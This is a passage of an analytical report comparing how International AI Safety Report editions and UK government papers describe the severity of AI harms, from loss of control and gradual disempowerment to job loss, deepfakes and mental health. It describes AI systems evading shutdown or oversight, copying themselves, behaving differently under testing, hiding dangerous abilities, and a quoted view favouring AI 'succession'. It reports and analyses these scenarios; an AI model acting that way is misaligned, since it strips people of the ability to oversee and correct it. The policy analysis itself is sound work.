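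The report's phrase "outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that marginalisation and extinction are about equally bad, or that outcomes range from one up to the other. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio and other researchers published a month after the report's 2025 edition, is clearer. It distinguishes likelihood from severity and describes loss of control as a risk whose severity "could go as far as human extinction". This puts extinction at the far end of the scale and allows for less severe outcomes.

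### Sudden and gradual routes

A diagram caption in the 2025 edition mentions that these scenarios can also be divided into sudden "decisive" ones and gradual "accumulative" ones. The terms come from Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). In her decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. The usual example is a takeover by a superintelligent system. In her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually make society less resilient, until an event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover.

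Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040. By then, AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop more dangerous pathogens. Mass surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems would destroy civilisation by itself, but each makes the others harder to deal with.

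Kasirzadeh's example challenges the usual way of grading severity. She notes that people generally separate existential risks from social ones by how widely the effects spread and whether society can recover. By that standard, all the problems in her example begin as social risks. If they can combine into an irreversible collapse, they may be far more severe together than their separate grades would suggest. An assessment that covers risks in separate sections could grade each one correctly and still underestimate the overall danger.

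Kasirzadeh's distinction differs from the one between active and passive loss of control. A military system that nobody was checking could start a war in an afternoon, which would be passive and sudden. An AI system could also quietly acquire money and influence over twenty years, which would be active and gradual. Both distinctions classify how a catastrophe comes about, not what kind it is, and both of Kasirzadeh's hypotheses end in extinction or an unrecoverable decline.

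In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a passive, gradual route. They argue that even incremental progress in AI could cause an existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over the systems that society depends on. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* gives politics, the economy and culture as examples of these systems. People would lose influence as machines became more competitive than them in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. This would not require a hostile AI system or a single breakthrough.

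Governments are one example of why this could be dangerous. They pay attention to their citizens partly out of principle, but also because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that could get all its labour, revenue and security from AI systems would have less reason to listen to its citizens, so their votes might have less and less effect even if they kept the right to vote.

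Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, says in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that gradual disempowerment is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover, and might not take many years.

Accounts of gradual disempowerment differ on what it would be like for the people who lived through it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flow chart of one such scenario, in which AI becomes capable and widespread, people lose their place in the economy, and they end up unable to afford what they need to survive. In the production web story, people first become better off. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with a collapse of civilisation, whereas a society that had slowly disempowered its people could have a booming economy. If both outcomes were permanent, the first could be classed under Ord's scheme as a collapse and the second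 as a dystopia.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both Kasirzadeh's account and *Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that both assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption seems more of a problem for a scenario that ends in collapse than for one in which the economy grows as people lose power. AI development depends on chip factories, electricity and investment, which a society near breakdown might not be able to provide.

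### What changed in the 2026 edition

Two people who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* joined the writing group for the 2026 edition, but its section on loss of control covers only active scenarios. A footnote says that passive scenarios are distinct and that the chapter on human autonomy partly discusses similar cases.

| | Interim report, May 2024 | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
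|---|---|---|---|
| Test for loss of control | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI agents | No clear path to regaining control | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible |
| Worst outcomes | Catastrophic harm to humans; extinction only in a quoted statement | Marginalisation or extinction | Marginalisation or extinction |
| Why some experts think it deserves attention | Low likelihood, high severity | Modest likelihood, high severity | Sufficient likelihood, high potential severity |
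| Passage on consequences | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comparison with computer viruses | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2023 extinction statement | Quoted | Quoted | Not quoted |
| Passive scenarios | Delegation treated as a risk factor | Described briefly | Left to another chapter |

The 2026 edition keeps the phrase "marginalisation or extinction", but only in the key information box at the start of the section. The main text mentions only extinction. This fits the narrower scope, because marginalisation is easiest to imagine when people hand over control gradually. It could also follow an active takeover, as the comparison with chimpanzees shows, but the section doesn't discuss that possibility.

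The 2026 section omits the passage on consequences, including the comparisons with threatened species and viruses and the acknowledgement that pathways to catastrophe exist only in outline. These cuts, which may partly reflect the drafting process, affect both sides of the argument. Readers learn that some experts think extinction is plausible and a lot about how an AI system might escape control, but very little about what would happen next.

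The main text says that experts disagree about the "likelihood and potential severity" of loss of control, but the explanation that follows is about likelihood. Some experts believe that human extinction is plausible. Others think it implausible, because AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report treats this as a disagreement about severity, but the experts disagree about whether a loss of control would lead to extinction, not about how bad extinction would be.

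The 2026 edition does add something on what would make a loss of control worse. It identifies three features of the setting in which people deploy an AI system:

- **Criticality** is how important the systems it works with are, such as energy grids and financial networks.
- **Access** is what it can reach, including the internet and cloud computing services.
- **Permissions** are what it may do there, such as run code or move money.

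A customer service chatbot can do less damage than a system with access to cloud computing, which might be able to copy itself. This approach is practical because a company or regulator can restrict access and permissions before anything goes wrong. It also treats severity as an amount of damage. The same three features could make a blackout longer or a permanent takeover possible, and the section doesn't indicate where one kind of outcome ends and the other begins.

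The 2026 edition concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. That judgement rests on evidence from before December 2025, when models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power. Agents have become much more capable since then. Even so, in an October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, the evaluation group METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was still low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

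### What the wording leaves out about survivors

The sections on loss of control cover whether anyone could undo the outcome better than they cover the other four questions that distinguish one catastrophe from another, because both full editions include some test of recovery in the definition. They cover deaths only at the extreme of extinction, with no example of a loss of control that kills, say, a hundred million people and then ends. The term "marginalisation" partly answers who would decide what happens afterwards, since it implies that people would not. It doesn't specify whether AI systems, a few people who controlled them, or nobody in particular would decide.

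None of the three sections describes how survivors would fare. Living conditions for a marginalised humanity could vary widely, and optimists can reasonably argue that some would be pleasant. Retired people do little of a country's work and hold few of its important jobs, but many live well on savings and pensions because the law protects what they own. If AI systems did nearly all the work, people might similarly live on income from property. This argument is weakest on enforcement. Pensioners can vote, and their children and former colleagues want the law to protect them. People who had lost control over the courts and the police would rely on AI systems to keep respecting their property rights, and would have no way to make them do so.

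At the other extreme, marginalisation could include the suffering outcomes that Sotala and Gloor describe, such as a system keeping survivors alive in misery because they were useful to it. The sections don't mention suffering. There was no evidence about how future AI systems would treat people in their power, so it was fair not to guess. But there was no direct evidence about extinction either, and the sections include it as something some experts believe. They could have listed the possible conditions of survivors on the same terms. This matters because a government might make very different sacrifices to prevent a comfortable retirement than to prevent permanent misery, and "marginalisation" could mean either.

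The sections also cover little beyond human welfare. The *Science* paper listed the loss of the biosphere alongside the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. The 2025 edition cites that paper but mentions only the outcome for humanity, and refers to other species only as a comparison. Both full editions add that terms such as "deception" and "scheming" describe what an AI system does and imply nothing about whether it is sentient. That is sensible in a technical definition, but it leaves open whether the welfare of the AI systems would make an outcome better or worse.

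The 2025 edition does record one disagreement on this question. It says that some AI researchers believe humanity ought to cede control to superior AI systems, and it quotes a founding figure of modern machine learning as saying that "we should not resist succession". The edition presents this view as a possible motive for deliberately helping an AI system to escape control. The view also involves a judgement about severity, because a person who welcomes succession doesn't regard replacement by AI as the worst thing that could happen, and may not regard it as bad at all. The 2026 edition mentions people who think reducing human control would be desirable, but it leaves out the quotation and the idea that AI might replace humanity altogether.

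## How the report describes harm from misuse, job loss and dependence on AI

Outside its sections on loss of control, the report contains a good deal about how AI harms affect people. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* covers trauma, depression and suicide, and in the 2026 edition Bengio and colleagues discuss loneliness, emotional dependence and psychosis. But the editions have no common unit of harm, which makes it hard to compare risks.

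| Risk | How the editions express severity | Clearest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical attacks | General terms such as "weapons of mass destruction"; no death toll | None for harm |
| Cyberattacks | Disruption and damage; no deaths or total cost | Ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose 87% in a year |
| Single points of failure (2025 only) | Disruption across several sectors | None for harm |
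| Sexual imagery made without consent | Numbers affected, distress and reputation; also rights in 2025 | 2.2% of people in a 10-country survey said someone had made such images of them |
| Unreliable AI systems | Physical and psychological harm, money, legal liability | Potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions in one study |
| Job loss | Jobs and wages; also deaths and illness in 2025 | Risk of death 50–100% higher in the following year |
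| Loss of human autonomy (2026 only) | Skills, distress and numbers affected | 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of acute mental health crisis |

### Attacks and infrastructure failures

A biological attack could kill more people than any other kind of misuse, yet neither edition estimates how many. The 2025 edition reports that some experts believe engineered diseases could be far worse than any that occur naturally, but it doesn't give the death toll of a natural disease for comparison.

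Nearly all the figures in these sections describe what AI systems can do. In OpenAI's tests, evaluators preferred weapon plans from its o1 model to plans by experts with PhDs 72% of the time. A later OpenAI model, o3, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. Such results are mainly evidence about how likely harm is, but they can also be evidence about how severe it would be. The 2025 edition distinguishes between helping novices make existing weapons and helping experts design more dangerous ones. Help for novices increases the number of people who could carry out an attack, while help for experts could make an attack deadlier. When the 2026 edition appeared, researchers were still debating which group AI helps more.

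Bengio and colleagues explain why evidence in this field is scarce. Treaties and national security laws restrict experiments, governments classify relevant data, and publishing some results could help attackers. These obstacles make it hard to know how much AI helps, but they don't explain why the report gives no estimate of deaths. Death tolls for past pandemics are public, and the 1918 influenza pandemic alone killed tens of millions of people. The report could have used these figures to give a range without revealing anything dangerous.

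The 2025 edition describes how a state could use AI for cyberattacks on critical national infrastructure, causing "widespread disruption and significant damage", but doesn't explain who would get hurt. It mentions that attackers could expose hospitals' sensitive data, but not that patients might die if a hospital's systems stopped working.

The 2026 edition gives more numbers. Bengio and colleagues quote reports that ransomware attacks on industrial organisations, in which criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment, rose 87% in a year. The amount of data stolen by ten major ransomware families also rose 92.7%. These figures don't include the money or lives that victims lost. They are also weak evidence of harm from AI, whose contribution to the trend appeared limited. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity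 of cyberattacks.

The 2025 edition says that AI models could become single points of failure, meaning parts whose failure disrupts a whole system. Banks, hospitals and government agencies could all come to depend on a few models, so that a flaw in one would affect them all at once. The report gives figures for the market concentration that makes this possible, including the 67% of cloud computing that three companies control, but none for the harm, because there was no established method for modelling how failures would spread.

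The 2025 passage on loss of control refers readers to this section for catastrophes that could happen while people still control AI. But the section describes only disruption and doesn't explain how it would become catastrophic.

### Sexual imagery, fraud and manipulation

The sections on fake content describe victims' experience much more closely. Both editions describe people using AI-generated images to bully, blackmail or humiliate someone, and list psychological trauma among the results. The 2025 edition adds that proving an image is fake doesn't necessarily end the harm, because people often keep their first emotional reaction and the victim's reputation may never recover.

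The 2025 edition also describes some of this abuse as a violation of the human right to protection from attacks on one's honour and reputation. Its section on jobs cites the right to work in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Citing a right identifies the kind of harm and shows that it is serious even if there is only one victim, but is less useful for comparing two violations of the same right. The corresponding sections of the 2026 edition don't mention rights.

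Several of the figures on sexual imagery are easy to misread. Both editions report that 96% of deepfake videos, which misrepresent real people, are pornographic, but this share of videos doesn't show how many people they harm. The 2025 edition dates the estimate to 2019, before today's image generators existed, while the 2026 edition gives no date. Bengio and colleagues also cite a survey in which 15% of UK adults reported having seen pornographic deepfakes, but this counts viewers rather than people harmed.

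The 2.2% figure is more useful because it counts victims. It comes from a survey of more than 16,000 people, so at least 350 of them said that someone had made intimate images of them without consent. The true rate could be higher, since victims may be too embarrassed to report the images or may not know they exist. The figure doesn't distinguish someone who deleted one image and forgot about it from someone who left school or a job because of the images. Both editions acknowledge a lack of systematic data on how severe these harms are.

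Money is the natural measure of how severe fraud is. Both editions mention executives who transferred millions to criminals and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to someone impersonating a relative, but neither gives a figure for total losses.

Most of the figures on manipulation measure how far AI can change people's beliefs. In one experiment, belief in the correct answers to trivia questions shifted by 17 percentage points after people talked to an AI system and by 9 points after they talked to another person. Changing someone's mind isn't necessarily harmful, and Bengio and colleagues include an experiment in which AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories. They also report that many ethicists regard manipulation as harmful in itself, because its victims are not in control of their own behaviour.

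That view treats loss of control over one's own life as a harm in itself. Neither full edition applies the same reasoning to humanity losing control of its future, and the interim report's remark that a lack of control is "not intrinsically harmful" suggests the opposite view.

### Job loss

The 2025 edition's section on jobs contains its most detailed account of harm to people. Workers who lose their jobs involuntarily and find new ones earn 5–30% less, for as long as 20 years. Their risk of death rises by 50–100% within a year. The edition also cites studies linking job loss to depression, suicide, alcohol-related disease and worse educational results for the workers' children.

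The figures on deaths match those in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, by the economists Sullivan and von Wachter (2009). They compared employment records from Pennsylvania in the 1970s and 1980s with death records up to 2006. The 50–100% increase applied to men who had worked for the same employer for a long time, a limit that the 2025 edition doesn't mention. The effect then declined sharply, but the annual risk of death was still 10–15% higher 20 years later. The paper estimates that a worker who lost his job at 40 would lose 1.0–1.5 years of life expectancy if increases of this size continued indefinitely.

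A doubled risk can still be a small one. If 4 in every 1,000 workers would normally die in a year, an increase of 50–100% would raise that to between 6 and 8. A Dutch study of older men, *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* (2018), gives an absolute figure. Losing a job because a company closed raised the probability of death within five years by 0.60 percentage points. If a million similar men lost their jobs, this would mean:

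- 1,000,000 × 0.006 = 6,000 additional deaths within five years

Governments could therefore roughly compare mass unemployment with an attack or an epidemic. But both studies are about men with strong ties to their work, while early evidence in the 2026 edition suggests that AI has mainly reduced demand for people at the start of their careers. A graduate who can't find a first job may suffer differently from a 55-year-old steelworker whose plant has closed. The Dutch study also found evidence that job loss affects mortality through stress and changes in lifestyle, so the effect might be smaller where displaced workers had more support.

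In the 2026 section on jobs, Bengio and colleagues give figures for employment, pay and exposure to AI, but don't mention deaths, depression or suicide. For example, about 60% of jobs in advanced economies involve tasks that AI could affect, and writers on one freelance platform earned 5.2% less four months after ChatGPT's release. They note that earlier waves of automation caused "significant hardship for displaced workers", but don't describe the hardship.

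### Mental health and human autonomy

The 2026 edition adds a chapter on human autonomy, which it defines as a capacity for self-rule. An autonomous person has goals that are genuinely their own and the freedom and ability to act on them. Autonomy requires competence, meaning the capacity to understand a situation, make plans and regulate one's behaviour.

Much of the evidence concerns people's competence. In one study, after three months of working with AI, clinicians were 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. The chapter treats this as a loss of skill, although a missed tumour can also lead to a patient's death. In a second study, which had 666 participants, heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a test of critical thinking. The test relied on self-assessment, and the association doesn't show whether the heavier AI use or the weaker critical thinking came first.

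The chapter's most striking figure is about mental health. OpenAI's data indicates that around 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs consistent with an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. Bengio and colleagues combine this with an estimate of 700 million weekly users:

- 700,000,000 × 0.0007 = 490,000 people

Some of these people would have been in crisis without ChatGPT, and people who are already unwell may use chatbots more, so the number doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how many similar people show the same signs without using chatbots. Bengio and colleagues find no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem, although recent research suggests they might amplify delusions in people who are already vulnerable. Some chatbots designed for mental health care have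 produced small to moderate improvements in people with depression.

OpenAI also found that about 0.15% of weekly users, or just over a million people by the same arithmetic, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Studies of AI companions (chatbots designed for emotional relationships) have had mixed results. In some, heavy use is associated with more loneliness and less contact with other people. Others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or make no measurable difference to social health.

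The chapter is about individuals, except for a few sentences near the end that cover scenarios similar to passive loss of control. If people's judgement deteriorates, they may become less able to oversee AI in critical sectors, and many individual losses of autonomy could together affect society as a whole. Bengio and colleagues call these possibilities "highly speculative". Under permanent disempowerment, people could be healthy and prosperous but unable to govern themselves. The chapter's definition of autonomy would help explain what they lose, but the edition doesn't use it that way.

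### Why the report measures distress but leaves out survivors' lives

These sections differ from those on loss of control partly because of the evidence available. Researchers can survey victims of fake imagery and follow displaced workers through official records for decades, but they can't study a society whose AI systems have escaped human control, because there has never been one.

The 2025 edition discusses the health effects of losing a job to AI without direct evidence, using figures from workers who lost their jobs decades before ChatGPT existed. It could similarly have used research on prisoners or colonised peoples to suggest how a marginalised humanity might live. That comparison would be much weaker, because colonial rulers were human and often needed the people they ruled, whereas a redundant worker is in a fairly similar position whether they lost the job to a machine or a recession.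 It couldn't support an estimate of survivors' suffering, but it could support a list of possible living conditions.

The changes to the section on jobs also show that the report's contents didn't depend on evidence alone. The 2026 edition dropped the research on deaths and depression, although that research was just as strong as in 2025.

The omission of survivors' suffering from the discussion of loss of control more likely reflects a gap in research than a belief among the experts that such suffering is unimportant. Research on loss of control has concentrated on how AI systems might escape, with much less on what would follow. Neither edition argues that survivors' suffering is unimportant, and the attention they give to trauma and loneliness counts against that view. The omission may still influence readers. An official who learns that unemployment can lead to suicide, and that loss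 of control can lead to "marginalisation or extinction", may assume that survival is the only concern in the extreme case.

### Animals and AI systems

The 2025 and 2026 editions both note that words such as "scheming" and "deception" don't imply sentience, and the 2026 note also covers consciousness and subjective experience. These notes leave open whether an AI system could suffer. The risk chapters don't return to the question or list harm to AI systems among the possible harms. Bengio and colleagues come closest when they remark that people who grow attached to AI systems may try to remove restrictions on them "for ethical reasons". Those reasons presumably include concern for the systems' welfare, but the report treats them only as a motive for helping an AI system undermine human control.

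In practice, both editions measure severity by what happens to humans. The 2025 edition mentions animals mainly in definitions and analogies. It defines a pathogen as a microorganism that can cause disease in "humans, animals, or plants", which would include an engineered pathogen that killed livestock or wildlife, but the section on biological attacks doesn't assess that possibility. It also uses the example of a dog that stays off the sofa only while its owner is home to illustrate how an AI system might behave well only when observed.

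### What the narrower scope removed

The 2026 edition changed its focus to "emerging risks", which removed some kinds of harm from the report altogether. A footnote gives bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples.

The 2025 edition described biased AI systems that underestimated the medical needs of patients from marginalised groups, or reinforced stereotypes about women and older people. Part of the harm is that these systems treat some people worse than others, and a count of deaths or money lost doesn't measure this unfairness.

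Environmental damage was among the harms the 2025 edition measured best. Training Meta's Llama 3 models produced emissions equivalent to 11,380 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Combining several estimates, the edition suggested that AI accounted for 0.06–0.17% of all greenhouse gas emissions. These numbers were uncertain, but governments already use the same unit to compare industries.

The new scope also changed whose distress the report describes. The 2025 section on the global divide in AI research covered workers in poorer countries who label data for AI companies. Some of them have to look at graphic material, which can lead to post-traumatic stress disorder. The 2026 report drops that section. Its chapter on autonomy has more about distress, but nearly all of it concerns people who use AI rather than the workers who help make it.

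The footnote doesn't mention single points of failure, which also no longer have their own section. A focus on emerging risks is a weaker explanation for this change, since a failure that spread through banks, hospitals and power companies would be new and could be very large. In the 2026 section on reliability, Bengio and colleagues still cover a small part of the idea, noting that AI agents built on the same model may all fail in the same way.

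## How UK government papers describe catastrophic and existential harm

A week before the Bletchley summit, the UK government published three papers on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, said in the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* that the UK was the first country to summarise these risks formally. The papers show how UK officials described very bad outcomes months before an international group of experts did so in the first edition of the International AI Safety Report.

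### The discussion paper

The main paper is the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit. The government added a note that the paper does not represent official policy or the views of the eight outside experts who commented on it, including Yoshua Bengio.

The paper's introduction describes the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust in AI that would "permanently deny us and future generations" its benefits. Like Bostrom's permanent stagnation, this is a permanent loss of something good, but on a much smaller scale. The government gave this risk as the reason for discussing all the others, which the paper groups into societal harms, misuse and loss of control.

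The section on loss of control describes two routes. In the first, people hand control over:

1. Organisations use AI systems that don't reliably do what people want, because they are cheaper than human decision-makers or at least as effective. Medical algorithms that have misdiagnosed patients are one example.
2. As the systems improve, competition pushes organisations to give them more important work. People also tend to overestimate how reliable they are.
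3. Production comes to depend on AI, so it costs more and more to bring human control back. The systems may also change the economy in ways that people don't understand, which makes them risky to remove.
4. AI systems steer society against its long-term interests, although no developer intended this. Many people may notice and still be unable to stop it, as with climate change.

In the second route, AI systems act to increase their own influence. A system would need to be disposed to reduce human control and able to do so despite countermeasures. The disposition could come from a person who instructs it to protect itself, or from goals that its developers never intended. The abilities it might use include manipulating people, breaking into computers, and surviving and copying itself online without help. No system could survive and copy itself this way in 2023. The two routes can combine,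 since a system that already runs much of the economy has less influence left to gain.

These routes closely resemble the passive and active loss of control in the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The discussion paper gives the passive route more attention than the 2025 edition does, and its fourth step comes close to describing permanent disempowerment. But the paper doesn't explain whether a society that AI steers badly has already suffered a catastrophe or is only more likely to suffer one later.

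According to the paper, many experts are concerned that loss of control could be "permanent and catastrophic". Using both adjectives is helpful because loss of control can be permanent without being catastrophic, as with old computer viruses. The section doesn't define "catastrophic", but it states that loss of control would be a catastrophic risk only if AI systems had some control over "systems with significant impacts, such as military or financial systems".

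This condition excludes a chatbot that nobody can delete but that has access to nothing important. It excludes little else, since the trading algorithms behind the 2010 flash crash would already have met it. The two examples also involve different harms. An AI system that misused weapons could kill people within minutes, while one that wrecked the banks would first take away savings and jobs. The condition identifies where a catastrophe could start, but not how much damage would count as one, or what kind.

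The section ends by calling loss of control a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". It reports disagreement about whether AI systems will ever be capable enough, when that might happen, how likely they are to reduce human control, and whether the subject distracts from present harms, but not about how bad the outcome would be. Someone who thinks loss of control is almost impossible could still agree that it would be terrible.

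The discussion paper is much more specific about familiar harms. Its passage on cyberattacks lists physical, monetary, mental and emotional harm, abuse, discrimination, loss of access to essential services and loss of control over personal data. It also mentions the distress caused by fake kidnapping scams. Officials had real victims to draw on when describing these harms, but not when describing loss of control over AI.

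### How the Government Office for Science defined "existential"

The second paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, comes from the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence. More than 50 experts contributed to the paper, which looks ahead to 2030. It too is labelled as not being a statement of government policy.

A note at the end acknowledges that definitions vary and defines an existential risk as "a risk of human extinction or societal collapse". This definition is clearer than anything in the discussion paper, and it differs from the philosophers' definitions in two ways.

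First, the collapse doesn't have to be permanent. If civilisation broke down and people rebuilt it over two centuries, the event would be existential under this definition but not under Ord's, which counts only unrecoverable collapse. The note also doesn't specify whether the collapse has to be worldwide.

Second, the definition leaves out futures in which society keeps working but people have lost control of it for good. There would be neither extinction nor collapse if AI systems ruled permanently over comfortable people, or if a stable dictatorship used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow. Ord would call the dictatorship an unrecoverable dystopia.

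One argument for the shorter definition is that ministers can picture extinction and collapse, whereas philosophers still disagree about what "humanity's long-term potential" means. But the Office could have added "permanent loss of human control" without using the word "potential", and its paper describes how such a loss might happen.

### Three pathways and five capabilities

The Government Office for Science drew on other researchers' work to set out three pathways by which AI could present "catastrophic or existential risks". It didn't distinguish between the two kinds of risk.

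- **Misalignment:** a self-improving system that can act in the physical world without oversight pursues its goals in a way that harms people. It also has to be able to avoid correction or being switched off.
- **Single point of failure:** intense competition leaves one company far ahead. Its model comes to control several essential systems, or to underlie the other models that do, and these systems then fail in unexpected ways.
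- **Overreliance:** people give AI more and more control over critical systems until they depend irreversibly on technology they don't fully understand. When something goes wrong, they can't contain it.

The second pathway is missing from the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which describes single points of failure only as a source of disruption. The Office treated them as a possible cause of catastrophe, but didn't explain how many systems would have to fail, or for how long.

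The third pathway involves irreversible dependence, but not necessarily irreversible damage. Modern cities already depend on electricity and couldn't give it up without great suffering, yet most people don't regard that as a catastrophe. The harm in this pathway comes when the systems fail. As with the discussion paper, it is unclear whether permanent dependence on AI would be bad if the systems kept working well.

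The paper then lists five capabilities that could make an existential risk more likely:

- acting autonomously in pursuit of goals
- evading shutdown or oversight, for example by copying itself
- cooperating with other highly capable AI systems
- situational awareness, such as knowing when people are testing it and behaving differently
- improving itself

The Office wrote in its executive summary that an existential threat would require AI systems to outpace people's safeguards, gain control over critical systems and be able to avoid being switched off. These conditions fit misalignment much better than the other two pathways. In a case of overreliance, people might be able to switch the system off but would not dare to, because hospitals and power stations would stop too. Someone who read only the summary might therefore think that a catastrophe required a system that resists its operators.

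### "Cannot rule out" and "highly unlikely"

The Office found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future AI could pose an existential threat if it were misused, inadequately controlled or given the wrong goals. It added that many experts thought this highly unlikely.

The first part of this finding is weak, since nobody could rule out a technology that doesn't exist yet. It would be true whether the probability was one in five or one in a million. Its importance is mainly political, because a government office had put human extinction on the list of outcomes officials might need to consider.

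The phrase "highly unlikely" in the summary is ambiguous. The paper includes the "probability yardstick" used by UK intelligence analysts, which defines "remote chance" as 0–5% and "highly unlikely" as 10–20%. By that definition, the summary would mean that many experts put the chance of an existential threat at 10–20%. But the main text refers to a "very low likelihood", so the Office was probably using "highly unlikely" in its everyday sense.

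The yardstick has seven agreed levels of likelihood, from "remote chance" to "almost certain". The paper has no equivalent scale for severity, so analysts had no agreed way to distinguish a catastrophic outcome from an existential one.

### Five scenarios for 2030

The paper also contains five short scenarios for how AI might develop by 2030, with a focus on the UK. They differ in what AI can do, who owns it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. The scenarios are meant for testing policies and are not predictions. The Office left out largely benign futures, so the five don't cover the full range of possibilities.

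| Scenario | Main harms by 2030 | Benefits | What people fear next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Accidents, severe cyberattacks on infrastructure, conflict between blocs of countries | Rapid scientific discoveries | Terrorists with biological weapons |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Unemployment, poverty, inequality | Higher productivity; most users consider AI technically safe | More job losses |
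| AI "Wild West" | Fraud, espionage, violations of privacy and human rights | New digital industries | An unemployment crisis |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | Some disruption to jobs | Economic growth, better health, shorter working weeks for some | Uncontrolled superintelligence |
| AI disappoints | Crimes against vulnerable people, unsound automated decisions | Progress on safety, more willingness to cooperate | Continued economic stagnation |

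The Office didn't rank the scenarios, but some seem worse than others because the harm reaches more people, is physical, or is more than the authorities can keep up with. In the "Wild West", fraud is so common that the police and other bodies struggle with the volume. In the first scenario, attacks have more effect on the physical world. Duration also matters a little. The job losses in the second scenario might be temporary, though the Office acknowledged that this would be "little comfort" to the workers.

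The knife-edge scenario is among the best for people living in 2030. Most are happy to use AI assistants, the economy is growing, and AI is helping to solve major health problems. But what could happen next is worse than in any other scenario, because the company that built the system can't tell whether it is hiding dangerous abilities. In Critch and Russell's production web story, living standards likewise rose while people lost control.

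None of the five scenarios includes an existential catastrophe. They all end in 2030, when the worst dangers are feared but have not happened. It is hard to portray an irreversible outcome in a scenario that covers only seven years, and the format suits unemployment and fraud much better than permanent loss of control.

### Risks to 2025

The third paper, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, is an annex to the discussion paper and draws partly on intelligence assessments. It covers only the following 18 months or so and excludes military uses of AI, so it contains little about catastrophe. But it is the only one of the three papers to rank impact separately from likelihood.

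In the ranking, digital risks, such as cyberattacks, fraud and images of child sexual abuse, were the most likely and would have the highest impact. Political risks, such as large-scale deception, would become equally significant as more people used AI. Physical risks would probably rise as organisations built AI into infrastructure.

The paper ranks fraud and hacking above help with chemical and biological weapons, even though a single successful biological attack could do far more harm than any scam. The ranking makes sense if "impact" means the total effect that analysts expected by 2025, since the difficulty of obtaining materials would still impede sophisticated physical attacks. But that measure already includes likelihood, so the ranking doesn't show which outcome would be worst if it happened.

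The paper defines safety and security unusually broadly, to include the "protection, wellbeing and autonomy" of the population. In principle, an outcome that left everyone alive and prosperous but unable to make their own decisions would therefore be a failure of safety. The paper doesn't discuss that possibility, which would have been far-fetched over 18 months.

### The summit's own documents

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, which explained the event to participants and the public, defines AI safety as preventing and mitigating harm from AI. The harm may be deliberate or accidental, may affect anyone from one person to the whole world, and may be "physical, psychological, or economic" or of some other kind.

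This gives a list of types of harm and a scope, much like the rows of Bostrom's grid, which run from personal to global. Unlike his columns, it doesn't separate endurable harm from terminal harm. The list, which is explicitly incomplete, also leaves out losing power over one's own future. The note's two priorities for the summit were misuse and loss of control. It mentions loss of life under misuse but names no consequence of loss of control, saying only that such risks could emerge from advanced systems that people would want to be aligned with their values and intentions.

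On the first day of the summit, participants discussed these subjects at eight roundtables. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects the chairs' summaries, which the UK published as host and not as government policy. (The Bletchley Declaration is a separate document.)

Two of the summaries use "existential" in different senses. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the roundtable on loss of control. Her summary concludes that current models "do not present an existential risk", and repeats the Government Office for Science's finding about future models almost word for word. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired the roundtable on AI in society. According to her summary, AI systems that people already know about pose "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

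The two summaries use "existential" in different senses, which a quick reader could mistake for a contradiction within the summit. Teo's summary presumably refers to a threat to the existence of humanity or its civilisation, while Schaake's refers to a threat to democracy and a set of rights, which people could lose while remaining alive and well fed. The kind of threat Schaake describes can also be reversible, since countries have lost democracy and regained it many times.

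The wider use of "existential" is less precise, but it covers a case that the Office's definition misses. A permanent dictatorship could keep society orderly for centuries. The end of democracy would be an existential loss under Schaake's summary, but under the Office's definition it would be one only if society also collapsed. Neither summary discusses whether a loss of democracy caused by AI would be harder to reverse than earlier ones.

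### Later accounts of loss of control

The government launched the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit to test advanced models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. In December 2025, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarised two years of tests on more than 30 systems. The report describes the worst case as a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems", and argues that this outcome, though uncertain, is severe enough to deserve close attention.

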